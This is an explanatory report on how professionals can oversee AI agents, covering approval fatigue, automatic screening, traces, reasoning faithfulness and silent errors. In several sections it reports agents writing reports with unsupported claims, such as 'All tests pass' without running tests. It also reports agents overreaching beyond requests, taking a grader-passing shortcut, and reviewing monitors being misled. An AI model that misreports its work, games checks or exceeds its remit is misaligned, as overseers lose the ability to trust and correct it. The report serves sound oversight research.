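The agent used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and the participants had no money or clients at risk. An experienced bookkeeper would probably spot a bad write-off more often than the participants spotted a bad plan. But today's agents may write more convincing plans, which could make the remaining flaws harder to see. The results suggest the bookkeeper should change a plan only when she can say what is wrong with it.

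She also can't assume the agent will follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan still ended in the wrong result. A bookkeeper who approves a plan to pay ten suppliers should therefore see the payments before they go out.

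Checks partway through a task can save time. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, there is a 46 per cent chance that it makes at least one mistake. A supervisor who discovers at the end that step 4 was wrong may have to redo 17 steps, but if she checks after step 5, she has to redo only two. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks to minimise a task's expected total time. In an experiment with 48 people, these checks reduced completion time by about 14 per cent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. But because a model of this kind is designed to save time rather than prevent harm, it might not put a check before the agent sends an email, which takes almost no time.

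### Approval fatigue

If one request in 500 is harmful, a supervisor who approves every request without reading it will be right 99.8 per cent of the time. She also works faster this way, so she learns from experience to keep approving requests unread.

Many people turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that flaws in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without approval, often because it would otherwise have made hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

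Anthropic's August 2026 article on auto mode reports that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, and the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness.

Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment, and in each session replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers knew that none of their own files were at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also used the results to justify making automatic checks the default in its product. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline,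 because the stakes were the same throughout. (Testers who saw more than 50 requests may have differed from the rest.)

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In its February study, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from people who had joined after 19 September 2025. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5 per cent for new users.

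Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests more cautiously that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Both explanations could be partly right. The interruptions show that some people were watching, but not whether they stepped in at the right moments. Watching is also a poor safeguard for a clinic or law firm, because an agent can send a letter before anyone reacts.

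### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem goes beyond fatigue. They argue that developers design agents around the agents' needs, not those of the person overseeing them. The user has to judge the agent's steps while pursuing her own goal, and the agent produces more than she can read. She falls back on quick, habitual judgments, and people do not easily switch to careful analysis mid-task. She also gets less practice at the work itself, so her skills may fade. They describe this as "oversight degrades the overseer", building on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves operators least prepared when they most need to intervene.

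Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent did well. The paper also suggests that if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would encourage people to read even less. This could happen without any developer intending it, but it is a hypothesis that the paper does not test.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent needs the person to authorise actions while keeping track of a long plan. The usage data partly support both sides. Experienced users interrupt more often, which looks like adaptation, but the testers' attention seems to have faded within a single session. Neither finding shows whether professionals get worse at supervising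 an agent after months of doing it.

### Fewer requests or automatic screening

Asking for approval less often may not be enough. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, while others relied on a model to review them. The rest set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action.

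Standing rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked less of the agent's overreach. The share blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with individual approval and 14.5 points lower than with automatic review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then often agreed when the agent asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules, a person had approved 133.

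The three designs differed in several ways, so Yan could not isolate the reason for the gap. Eighteen requests may also be too few to produce the fatigue Anthropic found after 50. Even so, choosing "ask" only postpones a decision. If a bookkeeper already knows her agent should never pay a new supplier, she should choose "never".

A more informative request might help the prescriber decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises requests that ask only whether to allow an action, without giving context. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action. The prescriber needs something like: "Renew warfarin, same dose. Last clotting test five months ago. Cannot be recalled after collection." The test date should make her pause, because patients on warfarin, a blood thinner, need regular tests. She would also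 need to see what she asked the agent to do, so that she can tell if it has gone further.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents it all together. A clinic could list the day's routine renewals together and show renewals with a changed dose or an overdue test separately. Patients would have to wait for the batch, and a long list might tempt the prescriber to approve everything at once.

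Other ways to reduce approval requests give up more control. The *Reframing* paper notes that "always allow" rules silently expand what an agent can do. A sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can act freely, protects the user only if configured correctly. It also can't contain an agent that has to act outside it, for example to pay suppliers.

With automatic screening, a separate model reviews risky actions in the supervisor's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval. The reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found safer alternatives for four of those and had to ask the user about only three. At the coding company Cursor, about 7 per cent of chats with automatic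 review were interrupted (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*). In Anthropic's experiment, screening blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did.

Screening cannot guarantee that every harmful action will be stopped, however. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewing model could be misled into approving commands, and the model does not review what the agent does inside the sandbox. An early version of Anthropic's system missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic says screening should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

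These systems mainly screen for dangers in software work, such as deleted data and leaked passwords. None of the tests show that they would detect a prescription renewed at the wrong dose or an engagement letter to someone the firm cannot represent. A lawyer whose state bar forbids autonomous filing also can't satisfy the rule by having a second model approve the motion. Screening is most useful for routine actions that a professional would otherwise approve without reading, because it leaves her more attention for the prescriptions, payments and letters that need her judgment.

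## Following the agent's work through its record

An agent makes many decisions without reaching an approval point. The auditor's lease agent will not stop to ask which pages of a contract to read, or what to do about a lease that has run past its end date. She has to look at its trace to find out what it decided.

An agent writes some of its trace itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes the plan, in which the agent states what it intends to do, from the final report, in which it describes what it did. Between the two, the surrounding software keeps a log of the agent's actions as they happen. The agent does not write this log, so the log is the best check on the plan and the report.

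Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these records across 5,851 sessions with coding agents. A typical session had 59 actions and a final report with four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. This isn't necessarily a fault, since any summary has to be much shorter than the work. But reports were almost as complete in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code as in sessions where the code didn't need changing (the difference was 1.6 percentage points). A supervisor therefore can't judge the work by how thorough the report seems.

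Agents abandoned 28 per cent of their planned steps on average. When they departed from the plan, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work. (The comparison used broad types of action, such as reading and editing, so it does not prove that the reports were false.)

Some claims had no evidence to support them. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching some test files without running a single test. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for only 36. They chose claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so the share of all claims that have support may be quite different. A language model that judged the same claims accepted 37 of the 63 they had rejected, which suggests that a second model's approval is weak evidence that a report is accurate.

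If the lease agent reports that it checked all 200 leases against the signed contracts, the auditor should look in the log for 200 opened contracts. To do this, she needs to know what the agent must have done for its claim to be true, but not how the agent works.

### What the record leaves out

Even a perfect log lists only what the agent did. If the agent never opened the folder of lease amendments, the folder won't appear in the log, and the auditor will notice the omission only if she knows the folder exists. The log also won't list the discount rates the agent didn't consider. If the agent assumed that an expired lease had ended, the only sign may be a zero in a spreadsheet. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test of whether monitoring systems can find such choices, including assumptions that agents make because their instructions are incomplete.

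Sometimes a gap in the record is easy to see. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia. It answered from what it called "domain knowledge" rather than a web page. A user who asked to see the pages behind the answer would have found none.

More often, the trace is too long to read. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Zhang and colleagues went through 96 web tasks by hand and found that agents took about 12 steps per task, only three of which helped to check the answer. Their software for picking out the relevant pages missed about 14 per cent of them.

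### Why stated reasons can mislead

Many agents also display their reasoning, but it may not reveal what caused the result. Researchers test this by asking a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a suggestion that a particular answer is right. If the answer changes, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), early work found that suggesting a wrong answer or reordering multiple-choice options could change a model's answer without its stated reasons showing the influence. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. Those models are now old. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence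 that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than other models, but also that a model can appear faithful while omitting a key factor.

This matters when an auditor gives the agent both the lease contracts and the retailer's own figure for the leases. The agent's estimate could move towards that figure even though the agent discusses only rents and discount rates in its reasoning. She would do better to withhold the figure until the agent has finished.

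*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A written calculation of a lease's present value is therefore better evidence than a sentence explaining why an extension seemed unlikely. The auditor can also recalculate the present value. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that the reasoning an agent displays is not necessarily the model's full reasoning, but the auditor can still use it to decide where to look. If the agent writes that it expects the retailer to stay because of a recent refit, she can ask for the builder's invoice.

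### Three studies of people checking an agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, report three studies of how well people find mistakes with the help of a trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

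The researchers first watched people use the existing display. Participants ran three tasks at once: adding a pizza to an online order, listing a website's tuna appetisers, and working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, the person and agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine, the appetisers in five of ten and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve.

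In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. The researchers scored leniently, accepting the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else.

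The trace was wrong in the failed pizza attempt. It showed that the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

Next, the researchers tried three shorter ways to present a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's main actions, a written answer with citations that opened the relevant screenshots, and a list of the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants decided whether each answer was right, or could say they had too little information.

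| Presentation | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

The list did best but took the longest, and it differed from the flowchart by six judgments on wrong answers. With 23 judgments each, the true rates could plausibly be from 22 to 59 per cent for the flowchart and from 45 to 81 per cent for the list. Each presentation also had its own three tasks, so the list may have had easier ones. Eight participants had already used Magentic-UI in the earlier study.

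The researchers then built a new interface around the list and tested it on 12 new people. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant part of the trace. Each person judged four answers with this interface and four with one like the original, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual results spread), with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the old interface and 230 with the new one. The difference of 41 seconds is about two-thirds of the standard deviation of 62 seconds, which gives a *g* of -0.65 after the correction. The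 minus sign means participants took less time with the new interface.

Accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18), rising from 73 per cent (35 of 48 judgments) to 77 per cent (37 of 48). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with either interface. The whole improvement came from false alarms, or right answers judged wrong, which fell from two to none.

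Confidence changed more. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 7 with the old interface and 4.8 with the new one (*g* = 0.85). If ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of that size would put the average person using the new interface above about 80 per cent of those using the old one. A supervisor who accepts a wrong answer with this added confidence is worse off than with the old interface, because she has missed the same error and has less reason to look again.

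All of these estimates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy runs from -0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface might have made people noticeably less accurate or much more accurate. The interval for speed, -1.54 to 0.12, includes zero, and the one for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes it. A comparison of two separate groups would need nearly 500 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an accuracy effect of 0.18. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the interface's benefit.

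The experiment in *HANSEL* had a similar result. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 people working copies of the web pages behind an agent's answer, with the important parts highlighted. Participants who reached the right answer took an average of 130 seconds with these copies and 168 seconds with ordinary links and a step-by-step record. Their average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. But when the agent was wrong, participants found the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with the copies and 17 of 28 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

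### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

In the comparison of presentations, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A sensible process is some evidence that the agent understood the request, but many of its mistakes were in the details. In the appetiser task, the agent usually reached the right website but didn't scroll down to the relevant recipes. A flowchart box labelled "find ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent read a price or guessed it.

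The supervisor also tends to follow the agent's route. She sees that the sources it chose support the answer and may not think about the ones it passed over. One participant complained that citations "force us to think in the same way" as the agent.

The record should still show the agent's process. Some participants found errors by noticing that a step was missing, and those who had the list felt lost without the order of events. They went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for those with the flowchart and twice for those with the citations.

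### A list of requirements and assumptions

The aquarium task shows what such a list should contain. The family has two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and plans four visits in a year. With invented prices, the list might read:

- Requirement: the price of annual passes for the whole family. Found, $250.
- Requirement: the price of an adult day ticket. Found, $40.
- Requirement: the price of a day ticket for a five-year-old. Not found.
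- Requirement: the price of a day ticket for a two-year-old. Found, free.
- Assumption: the five-year-old's ticket costs $20.
- Assumption: the family does not live in Washington State.
- Assumption: tickets cost the same on all four days.

The agent answers that the family would save $150, because four visits at $100 cost $400. If the child's ticket really costs $30, the saving is $190. If residents also get $5 off each paid ticket, it falls to $130. The arithmetic is right in all three cases, so checking it would not help the family choose between them. In the test of the new interface, participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as calculations, and missed errors elsewhere.

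The list separates "not found" from "found" because participants wanted to know when the agent had looked for something without success. The new interface used a green tick for a completed requirement, a yellow question mark for an unknown one and a red cross for one that the evidence contradicted. But if the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the researchers still gave that requirement a tick, as an automatic system might. They suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

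For the retailer's 200 leases, the auditor might receive a list like this one, with the last column added for her own checks.

| Type | Entry | Agent's finding, or another possibility | Auditor's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Include every shop the retailer rents | Unknown: the agent had contracts but no payment records | Compare the list with rent payments from the bank account |
| Requirement | Use the signed contracts and all amendments | Not met: 11 scanned amendments were unreadable | Read the 11 amendments |
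| Requirement | Leave out rent that depends on a shop's sales | Met, with links to 23 clauses | Open several of the clauses |
| Assumption | The retailer will leave when it has an option to stay (64 leases) | It may be reasonably certain to stay in shops it has just refitted | Decide the largest leases individually |
| Assumption | Nine leases past their end dates have finished | The retailer may have renewed them | Look for recent rent payments |
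| Assumption | A 5 per cent discount rate suits every lease | Rates may differ with the length of the lease | Ask for the total at 4 and 6 per cent |
| Assumption | Service charges are not part of the rent | The retailer's accounting policy may include them | Read the policy |

She should start with the assumptions that could change the total most. Here those are probably the extension options, which in the earlier example affected the total far more than the discount rate did. If the agent wrongly left out a five-year extension for ten shops at £100,000 a year each, the total would be about £3.4 million too low. An auditor who didn't know that extension options matter might read the fourth row without checking it.

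An agent can also omit an assumption from the list because it doesn't recognise that it made one. Two participants in the interface test reasonably worried when an answer listed few or no assumptions. The auditor can guard against this by writing her own requirements before the agent starts and asking it to add to them.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a spreadsheet agent that works in a similar way. Before it starts, it lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values, and the user can edit the list. It then pauses after each important step to show the formula and the cells involved. In a test with 16 people, nine used the list, and five said it had flagged discrepancies they would have missed. Participants also gave fuller explanations of this agent's work than of an ordinary agent's,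 but they successfully completed about the same share of the work (53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent with the ordinary agent). One participant trusted the agent more and "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking it.

### Older experiments on explanations and deciding first

Researchers studied these problems before agents existed, mostly with AI systems that gave a person one recommendation at a time. Many hoped that explanations would help people reject bad recommendations, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude from this work that explanations often fail to improve people's understanding or decisions.

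Sabouri and colleagues describe a more encouraging result from 2023. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the answer easier to check. When checking didn't seem worth the effort, people accepted the AI's answer. This may explain why highlighted evidence speeds people up without making them much more accurate. Highlighting makes the marked facts easier to check, but finding an unstated assumption takes as much effort as before.

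Another approach is to make people think before they can accept a recommendation, for example by having them record their own decision first. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs, which they called cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance. But people preferred the less demanding designs, even though they performed worse with them. A vendor that chose features by customer satisfaction might therefore remove the ones that reduce overreliance.

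Deciding everything first makes little sense with an agent, because the auditor would have to value all 200 leases herself. She could instead decide first on just ten leases with extension options, much as the doctor would with test results in her trial. These older experiments did not involve agents, so it is uncertain how much this would help, but it would at least show her where she and the agent disagree.

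### How people follow agents at work

Developers have used agents longer than most professionals, but even they seldom watch an agent work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, monitored it while it ran and reviewed its output afterwards. Review was by far the most common topic. Most of the developers never went out of their way to read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and instead looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as a task taking unusually long.

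One reason may be that they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 also worked for the same company as the researchers, and agents now handle much longer tasks than they did in 2025. Still, several people interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, similarly skipped the reasoning or gave up on it because there was too much to read.

The developers took four shortcuts when reviewing finished work. They treated the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent when the subject was new to them. Skimming may be a reasonable way to save time on a low-risk task. Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject seems the most dangerous shortcut, because a professional then does the least checking on the subjects she knows least about. One developer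 released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month before, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement means less if both agents use the same model, as with the auditor and the retailer. Some developers also found that they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. People may not notice when they start checking less carefully. In preliminary research with 12 people, Dissanayake and colleagues found that users could describe paying less attention but might not recognise it at the time.

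Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents do ordinary research tasks. (Passi also worked on the developer interviews, so the two accounts are not fully independent.) They divide oversight into steering beforehand, monitoring live and auditing afterwards.

In their main example of auditing, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group instead of calculating an average for each fly and then averaging across the group. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. An accountant could have the same problem if an agent estimated a company's holiday pay from one typical department. The figure might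 be right this year but badly wrong next year if that department is no longer typical.

For live monitoring, Passi and Singh recommend showing a few signals that reveal a problem in time to act, instead of everything the agent does. One task at the laboratory was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher plotted the movement of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong. This check took seconds and required knowledge of flies, not language models. He was examining the agent's analysis rather than watching the agent live, but a supervisor could use a similar signal during a long task.

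Such a signal detects only some errors. The laboratory uses two programming languages, one of which numbers data from zero and the other from one. If an agent overlooks this, every label can shift by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible. The auditor could compare the first year's rent in the agent's calculation with the rent the retailer pays. This would probably reveal a missing group of shops, but not a wrong decision about an extension that starts in five years.

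A supervisor who steers an agent must decide how much to tell it. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about whether to give the agent only a goal and some data, or the intermediate steps as well. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse instructions but cost more to run with the detailed ones. The project's supervisor worried that detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that success would reflect the researchers' method more than the agent's ability. The auditor's trial of 30 leases could have the same flaw. If she tells the agent how to treat each unusual clause in those 30, she will learn little from a perfect score about how it will handle the other 170, where it must work out the treatment itself.

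## Checking finished work that looks right

A supervisor eventually has to decide whether to sign off on an agent's finished work, however closely she has followed it. If the work contains a silent error, nothing on the screen will prompt her to look further. Dissanayake and colleagues studied this decision with programmers, partly because researchers can check objectively whether a program works, which is much harder with a legal brief.

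### An experiment with silent errors

Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks, code with a silent error for two, and code that visibly failed for the other two. Participants had to get each program through automatic checks before submitting it, and were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They could also reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

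In one task, the program had to calculate what each club member owed, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In another, the program had to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and one starting at ten. Both programs passed the automatic checks.

Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had a result. Nine of the 12 participants fixed the refunds, but only one fixed the class times, so a different set of errors could have produced a very different average.

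After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the program met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 misses with a confidence rating (79 per cent), the participant gave a 4 or 5. On average, participants were almost as confident when they missed an error as when they fixed one (4.1 against 4.3 in the first three tasks, and 3.9 against 4.2 in the last three). Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had performed, but confidence on the later silent errors hardly fell.

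Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent error and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Some of that gap may be hindsight, because people who have just found an error know that their checking worked. Still, a supervisor who thinks she checked something less carefully than usual should probably look again.

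Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar mismatch. They showed 86 programmers short functions with AI-written statements of what each function's result must satisfy. Participants judged 74 per cent of the correct statements accurately but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 either way. Poor explanations raised it to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. The new trace display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* similarly raised confidence without clearly improving accuracy.

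### Who found the errors

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners in Python fixed 16.7 per cent of their silent errors, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages amount to two errors out of 12 and eight out of 14. The true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 45 per cent for beginners and from 33 to 79 per cent for advanced programmers.

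The participants were also programmers, so the findings apply to lawyers, doctors and accountants only by analogy. Silent errors may be harder to catch in other professions, because a programmer can run a program in seconds and see what it does, while a lawyer can't test a brief on the judge before filing it. On the other hand, the participants had little at stake, and one said they would have checked more if the tasks had mattered.

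Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks when they resolved the silent error and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing errors after finding them, so the difference doesn't by itself show that supervisors should take longer. Time also doesn't explain why some errors were easier to find than others. The refund task had the highest success rate and the shortest average time (6.1 minutes), while participants spent 8.7 minutes on the class times task and nearly all of them missed the error.

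A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors when the task came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern is real, a supervisor can't rely on remembering last month's mistake to stay alert.

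### What makes a check diagnostic

Participants rarely failed because they hadn't checked at all. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent error, they did something beyond running the required automatic checks. In 23 of those, the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code. In 40, participants examined something specific to the requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the error. Of these 35, they missed what the evidence meant in five, recognised the error but couldn't fix it in four, and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more errors by other routes.

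So once participants had revealing evidence, they fixed about three-quarters of the errors. In 34 of the 43 misses, they never had any.

A check is diagnostic if correct and incorrect work would give different results. Rerunning the supplied example gives the same answer whether or not the billing program handles refunds correctly, and so does a test with a cancelled charge. A test in which a member has a $50 charge and a $50 refund is diagnostic, because a correct program gives a balance of zero and the faulty one gives $50.

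How much a supervisor can trust a pass depends on how often the check also passes faulty work. Suppose 5 per cent of an agent's briefs contain a serious error. If a check passes every sound brief and 95 per cent of the faulty ones, a pass lowers the chance of a serious error only from 5 to 4.8 per cent. If it passes only 10 per cent of the faulty ones, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.5 per cent.

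The supervisor can design a diagnostic check by thinking of a specific way the work could be wrong, deciding what she would see if it were, and looking there. This takes knowledge of the subject, which may be why the more skilled programmers did better. People may also get better at it with practice. Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent errors in the first half of the experiment and 51 per cent in the second, although they were no more likely to do extra checks. More of their later checks concerned the requirements, and they recognised more of the errors. The feedback they received halfway through may have shown them what to look for, or they may just have got used to the tasks.

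An agent's check of its own work is often a weak test. An agent that has confused refunds with cancellations may repeat the mistake in its tests. A supervisor can let the agent write the tests, but she still has to know what they cover and what they leave out.

Some errors can't be found in the finished work, however carefully a professional reads it. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in the work of agents using simulated health records and had six AI models judge it. In 38 cases, the agent ordered treatment without first looking up a required laboratory result, and its final answer stayed the same. Judges who saw only the final answers couldn't tell faulty work from sound work when the answers were identical, and they flagged 56 per cent of the sound work as unsafe. When they also saw the agent's actions and the record's responses, they flagged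 only 7 per cent of the sound work and caught far more errors. The judges were AI models, but the logic applies to people too. A doctor can't tell from an unchanged final answer whether the agent looked up a potassium result, so she has to check the log or look at the result herself.

### Checks for three kinds of work

In the lawyer's draft motion to dismiss, every case has a green tick. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identifies five kinds of citation error in court filings: the case does not exist, the name and the reference belong to different cases, the page number is wrong, the quotation is inaccurate, or the case doesn't support the point. Searching for a case by name catches the first kind and perhaps the second. It would not have caught the error in a brief filed in Pennsylvania in May 2025, which cited a real decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a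 point about defamatory statements that the decision doesn't address.

To find out whether a case supports the agent's proposition, the lawyer needs to open the case, find the passage and compare the two. She might write down in one sentence what the court decided before she rereads the agent's sentence. She also needs a separate check for arguments that rely on facts outside the complaint, because no citation search can find them. If she writes the complaint's paragraph number beside each factual statement, the statements that came from her client's notes will have no number.

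These checks are worth doing even with a fairly good model. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, made one of the first two kinds of error in 6.57 per cent of its citations. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74 per cent chance of containing at least one such error.

Software can do some of the checking. An agent using GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of the citation errors that Liu and colleagues planted, but only 40.8 per cent of the passages it flagged were wrong. An agent using the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found only 62.8 per cent of the errors, but 76.1 per cent of the passages it flagged were wrong. Today's models may do better. A flag gives the lawyer a reason to open the case, but she can't skip a case just because the tool didn't flag it.

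Suppose an agent's medication plan lists no known allergies and normal kidney function, then recommends an antibiotic at the full dose. The doctor has to recheck those two facts at their source. Rereading the plan would not show whether they are wrong, because the dose follows correctly from them.

*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that an AI notetaker recorded 46 of 2,160 details incorrectly, or about 2 per cent, in simulated medication histories. It misnamed a component of a combination drug and, in one case, recorded an allergy to prawns as "nil known". The same mistake with a penicillin allergy could kill a patient, and comparing the treatment plan with the AI's notes would not reveal it, because the two would agree.

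The doctor should therefore ask the patient about allergies, or open the original entry that describes the reaction. She should also find the latest kidney result in the laboratory's own report and check its date. Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so an ordinary dose can become an overdose if the kidneys are failing. She should look up the dose in a standard drug reference instead of asking another chatbot. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) describes inaccurate and inconsistent dosing recommendations from language models for patients with kidney impairment.

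A bookkeeper's agent compares the company's ledger with its bank account and reports a difference of zero. The ledger could still be wrong, because two errors can cancel each other out, and an agent told to make the figures agree may have added a balancing entry. The bookkeeper should choose a sample of payments herself and trace each one to the bank's own records.

The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which covers how auditors confirm balances with outsiders, says that evidence from a knowledgeable external source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. If an auditor can't get a satisfactory confirmation of a cash balance, one alternative is to view the account directly on the bank's secure website. A spreadsheet of bank transactions compiled by the agent is weaker evidence, because the agent could have left something out. The standard also says that a blank form,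 on which the bank fills in the balance, may be more reliable than a form that states the balance and asks the bank to agree. A bookkeeper can likewise read each amount on the bank's website before she looks at the agent's figure.

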